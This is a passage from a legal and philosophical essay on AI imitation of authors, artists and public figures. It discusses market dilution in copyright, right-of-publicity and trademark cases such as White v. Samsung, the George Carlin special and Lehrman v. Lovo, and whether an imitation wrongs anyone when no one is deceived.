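A client who knowingly chooses a cheap imitation is not mistaken about who made it, and the picture may not change what anyone thinks of the artist, but the artist has still lost a sale. In 2025, a judge and a government office both said that copyright law might count such losses if there are enough of them.

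In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from unauthorised online libraries and using them to train its language model, Llama. Meta relied on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal trial court for northern California, regarded the fourth, the effect on the market for the copied work, as the most important.

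Chhabria considered three ways training might harm the market for the authors' books. First, a model might reproduce the books, but nobody had got more than fifty words of any of them out of Llama. Second, the authors might lose the fees Meta would otherwise have paid for permission. He rejected this argument as circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of the fee for licensing it. Third, people might use models like Llama to produce endless books that copy no one but still compete with the originals, a harm he called *market dilution*.

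Market dilution is easily confused with trademark dilution, but trademark dilution law protects only famous names, whereas Chhabria expected market dilution to harm mostly unknown authors. He doubted that AI books would take many sales from Agatha Christie, whose readers want her books in particular, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also expected the effect to be weaker for memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them, than for gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels, which he thought were easier to replace.

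Chhabria thought that plaintiffs with this argument would often win, but these authors lost because they had barely made it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after it released Llama 3, and they had no figures of their own. To rule for them, Chhabria would have had to assume that Llama could write such books, that people would use it to do so, that readers would buy the results instead of human work and these thirteen authors' work in particular, and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at all this. He admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

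A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had reached a similar view in a report on AI training. Geddes quotes its example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels entering the market and reducing sales of the human-written novels on which the AI was trained. The Office went further than Chhabria on a point that matters to illustrators, saying explicitly that a model can dilute a market by generating material in a similar style. It also cited a submission which argued that an artist makes a style valuable through a whole body of work, and that an image generator creates a second, very similar body of work that competes with it.

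Two days before Chhabria's ruling, his colleague William Alsup had dismissed the same worry in a suit against Anthropic. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also produce an explosion of competing works, and held that copyright law isn't concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person could use a model to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

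The authors whose judge took lost sales seriously received nothing, but those who sued before Alsup did better. *Training on Trial* (2026) recounts that he held Anthropic's use of pirated books to be infringing, which led to one of the largest settlements in the history of American copyright litigation.

Geddes thinks the market dilution theory is a mistake. She describes it as a new test, *substitutive similarity*, in which a work infringes because it could replace another, however little of its expression it shares. Her two main objections are that judges would mix the factual question of how much the defendant copied with moral disapproval of people who profit from others' work, and that human artists would suffer. Anyone who writes a romance novel, for example, is trying to take readers from other romance novels.

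Her second objection seems stronger as a prediction than as a description. Chhabria was deciding whether to excuse Meta's admitted copying of whole books, not whether Llama's output infringed anything. A novelist who reads a hundred romances and writes her own has made no copies that need an excuse, so she would never face that question. But courts sometimes extend a rule to cases it wasn't designed for, as they did when they extended initial-interest confusion from pianos to metatags. The Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour broad fair use, warned in a brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

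That brief is one of 56 that outsiders have filed in the copyright suits against OpenAI, where the plaintiffs are now arguing market dilution. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, criticizes the theory as new and untested. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), published on 3 December with the subtitle "Competition Is Not Infringement", also criticizes it.

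### Evidence of lost demand

Chhabria wanted to know whether readers would accept an imitation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose fifty celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and had both people and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in each one's style. The human imitators had creative writing degrees from leading American programmes. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

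When the models had only instructions and some examples, the 28 readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of between six and eight to one. The 516 general readers saw no difference in style and liked the AI's writing better. The researchers then *fine-tuned* a version of ChatGPT on each of thirty authors, training it further on that author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI. The researchers estimated that a reader with a writing degree would choose it 74 percent of the time for style and 58 percent for quality, and a general reader 80 and 70 percent of the time. The median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, not counting the work of turning AI passages into a coherent novel.

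The experiment shows that imitation good enough to please readers is cheap to produce. It is weaker evidence of how many sales an author would lose. The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, but no reader compared them with Han Kang herself. The passages were also anonymous, whereas people who buy a Han Kang novel want it partly because she wrote it. Chhabria's guess that famous authors are fairly safe could still be right.

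The same researchers, working with Xinyue Liu, then looked at actual sales in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 through a program that detects AI writing. A fifth of the books had substantial AI text, meaning the program flagged more than a quarter of the book. None disclosed whether they contained AI text. These books earned only about 11 percent of the revenue in their first months on sale, but by the second quarter of 2026 they had around a fifth of all sales in the sample.

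The study's most striking figures are its least informative, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The number of titles that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, but the sample was nearly empty at the start, so any count would have grown enormously. Revenue grew 8.9-fold, so each title earned less than half as much on average. Many of the later titles, however, were a year or two old, by which time most novels sell slowly.

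To deal with this, the researchers compare books over the same period, from advance orders to ninety days after publication. Revenue per book over that period rose in 2024 and then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common. The figures for books with no AI text are better evidence, because an increase in poor AI books can lower the average for all books but not, by itself, the average for human-written ones.

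These results don't prove that AI caused the fall, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as associations. Eight genres is a small sample, and fantasy may simply have been in fashion. The detector may also have missed some AI text. In the earlier experiment, a previous version flagged only 3 percent of the passages from fine-tuned models. The newer version may do better, but if some of the books with "no AI text" came from fine-tuned models, the comparison between human and AI books is less reliable than it looks.

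The missing labels matter most for the question of whether authors lose sales even when readers aren't deceived. Some readers may have known or not cared that a machine wrote their novel, but others would not have bought it had they known. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that not disclosing AI use gives AI books an advantage, but say they have no data to show it. So the figures may reflect a good deal of ordinary deception about how the books were made.

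The study also does not measure the imitation of particular authors. Its closest measure is a count of rare phrases, such as "cross my eyes and puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk", that appear in at most five earlier books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Such phrases made up 41.6 percent of the text of the bestselling AI books, 37.2 percent of the human bestsellers and 19.1 percent of a set of prizewinning and shortlisted novels. Among the AI books, those that reused more of them also earned more. This is compatible with AI books making money from other people's distinctive writing, but the researchers could not trace any passage to a particular source, and human bestsellers reused rare phrases nearly as much.

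There is no comparable study of illustrators. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, who reported that AI had brought them more stress and fewer job opportunities. Like the Association of Illustrators' survey, it doesn't separate work lost to imitation from work lost to cheap AI pictures in general.

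### Losing to a competitor

Businesses take customers from one another every day, and nobody thinks the loser has been wronged. Photographers took a great deal of work from portrait painters. A caricaturist who would have drawn the mayor if the image tool had not existed seems to be in the same position as the painters, since he lost only the job. An illustrator whose style the tool imitates suffers the same kind of financial loss when she loses a commission, so if the caricaturist has no complaint, she needs to explain why she has one.

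Chhabria reasoned that the competitor built its product out of her work. Courts had earlier excused video game companies that copied a console maker's code to learn how to make their own games run on the console. He distinguished those cases because the companies learned only how the console functioned and did not draw on anything creative. A language model learns from the creative part, the choice and order of words, and Chhabria did not think competition on those terms was legitimate. On this account, the wrong is the copying, and the lost sales show how serious it is.

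Under this answer, the rival caricaturist can make the same argument as the illustrator if the toolmaker also trained on his drawings, even though nobody has ever asked for a picture in his style. If the toolmaker didn't, the rival has no claim, even though he lost the same job. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this consequence in a footnote, where they say that competition without copying is not infringement.

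Chhabria's comparison also makes the illustrator's losses smaller than they first appear. He compared the world as it is with one in which companies trained their models without copyrighted works, not with a world that has no AI. Suppose a hundred people who would have hired a local caricaturist use the tool instead, and ninety of them would have accepted any competent cartoon. A tool trained only on drawings that are out of copyright might have taken those ninety anyway. If so, she can trace at most the other ten to the use of her work and that of other living artists. Chhabria expected the difference to be large for books, because copyrighted books make a model noticeably better at long texts, but it could be slight for a joke picture of a mayor.

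Judge Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write is still a problem for the artist's complaint. A young artist who studied her drawings for two years and then undercut her would also have learned from the creative part of her work, and would have broken no law or custom. Judge Chhabria replies that the machine does this on a vastly greater scale. Scale does increase the harm, but a thousand young artists could ruin her as thoroughly as one machine, and it would be odd to say that each of them had wronged her because there were so many others.

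The scale of AI imitation is a better reason to change the rule than to blame the man who asked for the picture. Leaving style free to copy did artists little harm when imitation took years of practice. If a convincing imitation now costs $81, an artist who spends ten years developing a way of drawing may have it to herself for only a week. Fewer people might then develop new styles, and the public would have fewer to enjoy or copy. A legislature could reasonably change the rule for that reason even if it thought no single imitation wronged the artist.

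Geddes proposes that Congress require AI companies to list the copyrighted works behind a picture in its *metadata*, the information stored with the image file, so that people who like the style can find the person it came from. She points out that popular adaptations send people back to the originals. Almost a third of the 80 million copies of *The Lord of the Rings* that readers had bought since 1938 were sold between 2001 and 2003, when the films came out.

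However, most people who see a film of a novel still have a reason to read the novel, whereas someone who already has a finished caricature has no reason to commission another. The man who wanted the mayor drawn also didn't need to be told whose style it was, since he had asked for the illustrator's style by name. Crediting her in the file's metadata might bring her a customer from the forum, if the forum's software kept the metadata and someone there looked at it.

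## Impersonating a person when everyone knows it is AI

The man who ordered the caricature used the illustrator's style, which anyone may copy, and the mayor's face, which the law treats differently. In much of the United States, a business needs a person's permission to use their face, name or voice to sell things, even if nobody is fooled. This *right of publicity*, a person's legal control over commercial use of their identity, comes chiefly from state law. The mayor has no claim over the caricature, because the man was joking about a politician and selling nothing. If the picture had advertised a car dealer, the mayor could have objected even if it confused no voters.

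### The robot in the blond wig

Vanna White turned the letters on the American game show *Wheel of Fortune*, which about forty million people watched every day. Samsung ran a series of humorous magazine advertisements set in the twenty-first century. One of them, for video recorders, showed a robot in a blond wig, a gown and jewellery standing beside the show's game board, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its advertising agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. They paid the other celebrities in the series but did not pay White or ask her permission.

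White sued, and in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992) the Ninth Circuit let most of her case proceed. She lost under a California statute that protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, because a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness. But California judges had also developed a right of publicity, and Judge Goodwin, writing for the majority, held that it protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. He relied on earlier cases in which a company sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, using the phrase that introduced the talk-show host Johnny Carson, and Ford hired a singer to sound like Bette Midler. He reasoned that if the law forbade only nine methods, a clever advertiser would find a tenth.

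A plaintiff under this right has to show that the defendant used her identity for its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. She doesn't have to show that anyone was mistaken.

White's third claim, under the Lanham Act, did require likely confusion. Goodwin accepted that the figure was "quite clearly a robot" and that White had no evidence of actual confusion. He still thought a jury could find that readers would believe she had endorsed the recorders, because the other celebrities in the series had. Some of Stable Diffusion's users also knew what kind of picture they were looking at but could be wrong about who had approved it. An "AI-generated" label on a picture of a singer has much the same effect as the robot's metal face, because viewers learn that she didn't pose for the picture but may still assume that she agreed to it.

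### Audiences who were told

In January 2024 the podcast hosts Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen released an hour-long video called "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead". Carlin, an American stand-up comedian, had died in 2008. According to the ABA Journal's *George Carlin’s estate sues over AI comedy special*, the video opened with "Dudesy", supposedly an AI, saying it had listened to all of Carlin's material and done its best to imitate his "voice, cadence and attitude". A voice like Carlin's then joked about mass shootings and billionaires over a slide show of apparently AI-made pictures.

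Nobody who watched the special from the beginning had reason to take it for a lost recording. Carlin's estate sued anyway, claiming infringement of copyright and Carlin's California publicity rights, according to Akin Gump's *A "George Carlin" Special Sparks Controversy* (2024). His daughter, Kelly Carlin, called it a "poorly-executed facsimile" by people who wanted to profit from her father's goodwill with his fans.

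The hosts' announcement that an AI had written the jokes was untrue. After the estate sued, a spokeswoman for Sasso told the *New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole script, according to the Daily Dot. She did not confirm whether the voice was AI-generated. The estate had argued from the start that it made no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the jokes. On the question of consent, it was right, because the hosts had used Carlin's identity either way.

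The estate's lawyer, Josh Schiller, also made an argument that fits the facts less well. According to LegalReader, he argued that the disclaimer at the beginning was not enough, and that an AI impersonation that seems authentic is very different from an impression by "someone putting on a gray wig and a black leather jacket", who is obviously not Carlin. Realism matters if someone might be deceived, as a person who received a thirty-second clip from the middle of the video might well have been. But realism doesn't explain why it was wrong to show the special to someone who had heard the introduction. To explain that, the estate needed the simpler complaint that the hosts had used Carlin's name and voice without permission to attract an audience.

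The two sides settled that spring, so no court ruled on these arguments. The hosts agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval, according to Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement*. TheWrap's *George Carlin Estate Settles Lawsuit With Podcasters Behind Purported AI Comedy Special* reports that they also accepted a permanent injunction, and that neither side disclosed whether any money was paid.

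The writing assistant Grammarly did something similar to writers, most of whom were alive. In August 2025 it launched Expert Review, which gave subscribers paying $12 a month comments under the names of well-known people, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin. Angwin describes the tool in her complaint against Grammarly's parent company, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). The program announced that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments under her name, such as "Lead with personal stake", appeared beside the user's text. A user who clicked on one learned that the suggestion was "inspired" by her.

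Angwin found out from another journalist's report. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the experts included living and dead academics, that the company had apparently asked none of them, and that it withdrew the tool as criticism grew. Angwin sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the company had used without consent. The case went to Judge John Koeltl in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026).

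Few subscribers paying $12 a month would have thought that Stephen King was reading their short stories, but they could reasonably have assumed that he had licensed his name. Angwin alleges that the company designed the tool so that people would think the experts had commented or were at least associated with the comments. Her case doesn't depend on users being misled, because she relies on publicity rights in California and New York and on the money the company made from the names. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) asks what happens in such a product when a person's identity "becomes part of what is being sold".

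One of the harms Angwin alleges is hard to fit into trademark law's usual categories. She fears that a student who follows the advice and gets a bad grade will blame her. She said in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits made under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex". The student could know that software wrote the comment and still conclude that Angwin gives bad advice, because the product presents its advice as derived from her work. A notice that AI wrote the comment would not correct this belief. He would have to learn that the comment was a poor imitation, and only somebody who knew her editing could tell him.

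The user of a face-swapping app is even less likely to be deceived, since he has put his own face on somebody else's body. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued the Ukrainian company behind one such app, Reface, for exploiting his likeness. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claim in 2023.

The dead cannot give permission for AI imitations of them. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, made many clips of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. She knew the videos were AI-generated, and presumably the people who sent them did too. In October, OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after some users made disrespectful videos of him and his estate objected. The company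 said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a likeness.

Control by families is a weaker safeguard than consent by the person. The actor James Earl Jones agreed before his death that Lucasfilm could recreate his Darth Vader voice with AI, as Cravens and Stott (2026) recount in *Who Owns an AI Celebrity*. They also describe a marketplace where the AI voice company ElevenLabs licenses voices associated with figures such as John Wayne, who died in 1979, too early to be asked about AI imitation. A rule that lets heirs sell permission prevents unpaid use, but it would not necessarily help a daughter who finds the imitation painful, because the heirs may disagree or someone outside the family may own the rights.

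### A voice as a trademark and a voice as a product

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Anonymous buyers on the freelance website Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. The buyers promised Lehrman that they would use his only for research, and told Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. In 2023 the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. By their account, the buyers had worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices by subscription, and Lovo had cloned both actors' voices. It was offering Lehrman's as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

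In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. His opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, takes the actors' account as true because the case was at an early stage. He rejected Lovo's arguments that trademark law can never protect a voice and that the actors were not famous enough, but he dismissed the actors' trademark claims because of what they used their voices for.

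Lehrman's clients paid him to read scripts in his voice, so the voice was the product, not a sign of its source. Oetken compared an earlier case in which a publisher had put three photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the photographs were part of the calendar's contents, and nobody would have taken them as a sign of who made it. Another court had found that a picture of Elvis Presley singing into a microphone in one of his jumpsuits probably could be a mark, because his side had used that pose to advertise his performances, but it refused to protect his likeness in general.

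Decades earlier, Tom Waits had won a case against the snack maker Frito-Lay, which had hired a singer to imitate his voice in a Doritos commercial. Cravens and Stott explain that listeners could have believed Waits had performed in the commercial or approved it. The "Kyle Snow" voice did not suggest that Lehrman endorsed anything. Lovo's customers wanted a pleasant voice to read their scripts and had probably never heard of him.

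Oetken also worried about what would follow if the actors won. A newcomer whose natural voice resembled Lehrman's could face a trademark suit, because infringement does not require intent. People can also sell unregistered trademark rights in their own identities. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his rights to a society, which later won a case stopping his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. Oetken quoted Jennifer Rothman, who argues in a later article that marks of this kind are tied to a person's autonomy and dignity in a way that ordinary marks are not.

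Lovo's frankness also helped it against the actors' false advertising claim, because it had advertised the voices as clones and boasted about how close they were to the originals. The actors did not allege that its advertisements had confused any customer. They did say that people who heard the podcast thought others would mistake the clone for Lehrman. On the *Mastercrafters* theory, confusion among such onlookers might have counted, but Oetken never had to consider it, because without a trademark the question of confusion does not arise. Post-sale confusion is therefore a seriously limited remedy for imitated people, since it can protect only those whose face or voice already works as a mark.

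American copyright law was little help either, because it expressly allows new recordings that imitate the sound of old ones. The best-fitting claim was under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the statute does not cover digital copies of living people and that its voices had invented names. Oetken rejected both arguments and thought accepting the second would open a massive loophole. Lovo's honesty about the cloning had defeated the false advertising claim but did not defeat this one.

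The actors have not proved their case. Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, and Oetken paused the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The company estimated its assets at $245,224, a small sum to divide among everyone whose voice it allegedly used.

### Why celebrities register their catchphrases

*Celebrity Trademarks and AI Deepfakes* (Sterba and Hintz, 2026) describes eight federal trademark registrations that Matthew McConaughey has obtained for recordings of himself. One covers the pitch and rhythm with which he says "alright, alright, alright", his line from the film *Dazed and Confused*. Others cover short silent videos of him, one lasting seven seconds on a porch and one lasting three seconds beside a Christmas tree. In April 2026, Taylor Swift's company applied to register recordings of two spoken phrases,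 "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift".

The appeal of federal trademark registration is mostly procedural. Publicity rights vary by state, and some states offer very little protection, while an online video reaches all of them. A federal registration lets the owner sue in federal court, creates a presumption that the mark is valid, and can lead to higher damages. McConaughey's lawyer admitted that his team did not know how a court would rule, but wanted "a vehicle to test it".

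Sterba and Hintz quote William McGeveran, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who calls trademarks "the wrong tool" for a real problem and says they "are meant for product-identifiers, not for people." *Lovo* illustrates this. If someone makes an AI McConaughey deliver a monologue on YouTube, viewers come for McConaughey, so he is the product, just as Ruth was in the calendar. A registered catchphrase would not cover a clone that reads a bedtime story in his voice without saying "alright". If a company used the clone to advertise its cars, he would have a good trademark claim, but he would probably have a good publicity claim even without the registration.

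Hintz accepts most of this and still thinks McConaughey made a smart tactical move. A letter from a trademark owner's lawyers is more alarming than one that cites a patchwork of state laws, and many imitators will give in without testing the claim. That accurately explains why the registrations are useful, but it is not a very good argument for them, because they deter people through the cost of a dispute, which is the same for a fraudster and for somebody who has made a harmless joke.

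Swift's two phrases fit trademark law more naturally. "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" at the start of a recorded message identifies the speaker, which is what a trademark is supposed to do. A fake message that opened with the phrase would misstate its source. The registration would protect her much less against an honestly titled song in her cloned voice.

### Laws that ask for consent

The laws that fit people better ask whether the person agreed. They differ a good deal in what they cover.

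| Law | Status | Needs consent | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | In force | Using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice in advertising or trade | News and matters of public interest |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Making a person's voice or likeness public, including a simulated voice | News, comment, criticism, satire and parody |
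| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US federal) | Signed in May 2025 | Publishing intimate images of a person, real or AI-made | Matters of public concern |
| NO FAKES bill (US federal) | Through a Senate committee in June 2026; not law by September | Certain highly realistic replicas of a person's voice or likeness | News, commentary, criticism, satire and parody |
| Danish copyright amendment | Proposed by the government in 2025 | Sharing realistic imitations of anyone's face, body or voice | Parody and satire |

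New York's law applies only to advertising and trade, so it doesn't cover someone who posts a cloned voice for fun. *Deepfakes, Deep Claims* (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2025) quotes Tennessee's broader law, which makes people liable for publishing or distributing someone's voice or likeness when they know that person has not authorised it. Cravens and Stott note that the act can also apply to makers of tools designed primarily to produce unauthorised voices or likenesses. One company could then be liable for what thousands of users produce, which is difficult under trademark law. But the maker of a general chatbot or image generator could fairly deny that this was the tool's main purpose, because such tools have many other uses.

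None of these laws lists a label as an exception. Cravens and Stott warn advertisers that an AI-generated label "is not a license", and a 2023 draft of the NO FAKES bill ruled out disclaimers as a defence. The laws concern consent, and the person in a labelled video may still have refused to be imitated. In practice, though, an obvious fake is often safer than a convincing one. Cravens and Stott contrast a fictional video of the footballer Erling Haaland as a Viking, which comments on World Cup mania, with a realistic video presented as a real interview. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal cover only realistic imitations, so Samsung's robot would probably fall outside both.

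The case for ignoring labels is clearest for sexual images. In *Is This Video Real*, Ullrich argues that trademark law is the best remedy for deepfakes (realistic videos that substitute one person's likeness for another's) because their main harm is confusion. He makes an exception for pornographic deepfakes, because people who watch them on specialist websites almost certainly know that they are fake, yet the videos still humiliate the person shown. He concludes that the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, cannot help that person, and suggests a claim under the right of publicity or for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

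Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone who knowingly publishes a fake intimate image can go to prison for up to two years if it shows an adult, or three if it shows a minor, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer. Websites had a year to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the act gives victims no right to sue. The offence covers AI images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, so a publisher might argue that printing "fake" across an image takes it outside the law. Courts should be slow to accept this, since the person shown is just as exposed when viewers know the image is AI-generated.

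The act punishes publishing such a picture or threatening to publish it, but not making one. A man who makes one of a colleague and never shows it to anyone has not broken the act, although she would have good reason to object if she found out.

These laws protect the illustrator much less than the mayor, because they cover a voice, a face or a name but not a manner of drawing. If the toolmaker put the illustrator's name on a menu of styles for paying customers, she might have a claim in New York similar to Angwin's. If the man typed her name into a text box himself, the toolmaker would have a stronger defence. The man was not using the tool for trade.

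### The free-speech objection

The best-known attack on publicity rights is Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993), which two colleagues joined. He wanted the whole Ninth Circuit to reconsider Vanna White's case, and complained that it was now unlawful for advertisers "to remind the public of a celebrity". He wrote that nobody would think of White without the game board, but that even a monkey in a wig and gown would remind people of her if it stood beside the board. He argued that the court had therefore given her a right over what she does for a living.

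Kozinski thought this would make parody nearly impossible. Nobody can make fun of *Star Wars* without a mock Luke Skywalker, and a mock Luke Skywalker reminds people of the actor Mark Hamill. Even a company that had paid for the rights to Batman could face a lawsuit from Adam West, who had played him on television. Kozinski also objected that California's rule would protect its celebrities everywhere, so an advertisement made in Florida could infringe the rights of a Californian whom its makers had never heard of.

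Goodwin had dismissed the parody defence because Samsung was selling video recorders, and wrote that a parody differs from a knock-off as fun differs from profit. Kozinski replied that *Saturday Night Live* also makes fun of celebrities for profit, and that advertisements are part of the culture. He recalled that the most memorable phrase of the 1984 presidential campaign was an advertising slogan, "Where's the Beef?" He was right that profit is a poor test of whether something is a parody.

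Supporters of the newer laws can better reply that Kozinski mainly objected to a right over anything that brings a celebrity to mind, with no exception for parody. The NO FAKES bill is much narrower. It covers highly realistic replicas, and its exceptions are written into the text. Kozinski observed that Samsung's joke would not have worked with a lookalike, because the point was that a robot had replaced White, so a law against realistic replicas would not have prohibited it.

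The Carlin special is a harder case. Its jokes were new and its subjects were political, so the hosts could call it commentary. Under California's leading decision on the point, which Cravens and Stott describe, a court must decide whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for a new work or the "sum and substance" of it. The estate had a good argument under that test, because the special had little appeal unless the audience felt it was hearing Carlin. But a brilliant routine would have had a better claim to be a new work, and his daughter's objection to it would have been just as strong. A judge applying the test would have to decide partly on artistic merit.

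Exceptions in a statute also don't remove the cost of litigation. Sasso and Kultgen took the video down within a week of the lawsuit and barely defended themselves, according to the Daily Dot. They may have had a weak case, but someone with a strong one might have done the same, because a podcaster who relies on the parody exception has to pay a lawyer to establish that it applies.

The man's caricature of the mayor should be legal under every law in the table, because it is satire about a politician and nobody would mistake a drawing for a photograph. Suppose he had instead cloned the mayor's voice, used it to record a cheerful confession to taking bribes, and posted the recording under the title "AI mayor tells the truth". People who saw the title would get the joke, but anyone who received only the sound file would hear what sounds like the mayor confessing. The exception for satire would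 have to protect the recording for both audiences or for neither.

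## Who is wronged when the user is not deceived

Anyone who saw the title "AI mayor tells the truth" would know that the mayor had confessed to nothing, but he might still object to the recording. The argument from deception, set out as a puzzle earlier, would dismiss his objection and the illustrator's too. It has three steps:

1. An imitation wrongs people only by deceiving them.
2. An AI imitation does not deceive a user who knows it is artificial.
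3. So it wrongs nobody.

Even if the user isn't deceived, onlookers may be, which trademark law calls post-sale confusion. It therefore doesn't follow from the user's knowledge that nobody is deceived. A defender of the argument can accept this and claim only that an imitation wrongs nobody if everyone who comes across it knows what it is. Only dilution and right-of-publicity claims challenge this narrower version, because they don't require anyone to be mistaken.

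A legal claim doesn't settle the moral question, though. In 1977 the US Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball whose act a broadcaster had televised without permission, partly because protecting such acts gives performers a financial reason to invest in them. A court could accept that reason without thinking the broadcaster had wronged him.

### Harm, wrong and the right to sue

Harming someone means leaving her worse off, while wronging her means breaching a duty owed to her in particular. A caricaturist who opens across town and takes the illustrator's clients by drawing better harms her but does not wrong her. Someone can also be wronged without being harmed, which philosophers call *bare wronging*. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the examples of a trespasser who crosses your land and damages nothing, and a woman who secretly photographs a man after promising him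 she wouldn't. He never finds out and loses nothing he would notice, but she has broken her promise to him.

The person who suffers when a duty is broken isn't always the person it was owed to. Suppose a woman promises her neighbour that she will water his father's tomatoes while the father is in hospital. If she forgets, the father loses the tomatoes, but she made the promise to the neighbour, and he could have released her from it. A rough test of whom an imitation wrongs is therefore whose permission would have made it acceptable. If the illustrator had given the man permission to make the caricature, she would have had no complaint, but the people on the forum would still have been mistaken about who drew it.

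American law also separates the person deceived from the person who may sue. Lexmark makes laser printers, and Static Control sold parts to firms that refurbished Lexmark's used toner cartridges. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court let Static Control sue Lexmark for false advertising over alleged false statements about Static Control's products. The test is whether the false statements injured "a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" (Justice Scalia's opinion, quoted in Tushnet, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*, 2014). Courts had already agreed unanimously that individual consumers lack *standing*, the right to bring a claim, for false advertising under the Lanham Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Clears District Court Jam Over Test for Standing in False Advertising* (2014).

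Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Redefines Standing Test for Lanham Act False Advertising Claims* quotes the opinion as saying that the injury occurs when deceived consumers "withhold trade from the plaintiff". The consumers' deception thus leads to somebody else's loss. This arrangement is practical, because a buyer who has lost a few dollars on a toner cartridge will hardly ever sue, while a company that has lost thousands of orders will. But it means that the law's interest in whether anybody was confused is a poor guide to whom the defendant wronged.

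### The misled onlooker

The simplest reply to the argument is that the imitation wrongs the onlooker, who comes to believe something false. This is close to Rothman's view that trademark infringement claims should mainly protect consumers from deceptive businesses, except that many onlookers are not consumers.

Sheff's contractualist theory, which draws on two principles from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, explains why a mistake about origin can wrong a buyer even if it causes her no loss. Suppose a company puts a rival's trademark on its shoes, and a woman buys a pair because she believes the rival made them. If the shoes are worse than the rival's, the company has led her to act on an expectation it did not meet, which violates Principle M. If they are just as good, the company has still violated Principle F, which requires people to keep their assurances. She wanted shoes the rival had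 made, perhaps for a reason nobody else would share, and the company had no right to decide that its own were an acceptable substitute.

The Second Circuit treats similar quality as a reason to find infringement, which Sheff thinks the economic account of trademarks cannot explain. If trademarks existed only to save shoppers the trouble of searching for good products, a copy of equal quality should worry a court less than a shoddy one. Sheff thinks his own theory explains the court's approach because it treats a trademark as a promise about who made the goods, which the seller must keep unless the buyer explicitly releases him.

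A man who knowingly buys a fake watch at a street stall has in effect waived any complaint against the seller, and nobody promised anything to the dinner guest who later takes the watch for real. Sheff believes that post-sale confusion is the only part of trademark law that regulates a sale because of what it conveys to third parties. If the guest has a complaint, it must rest on the ordinary duty not to mislead people. The wearer breached that duty, and the seller helped him.

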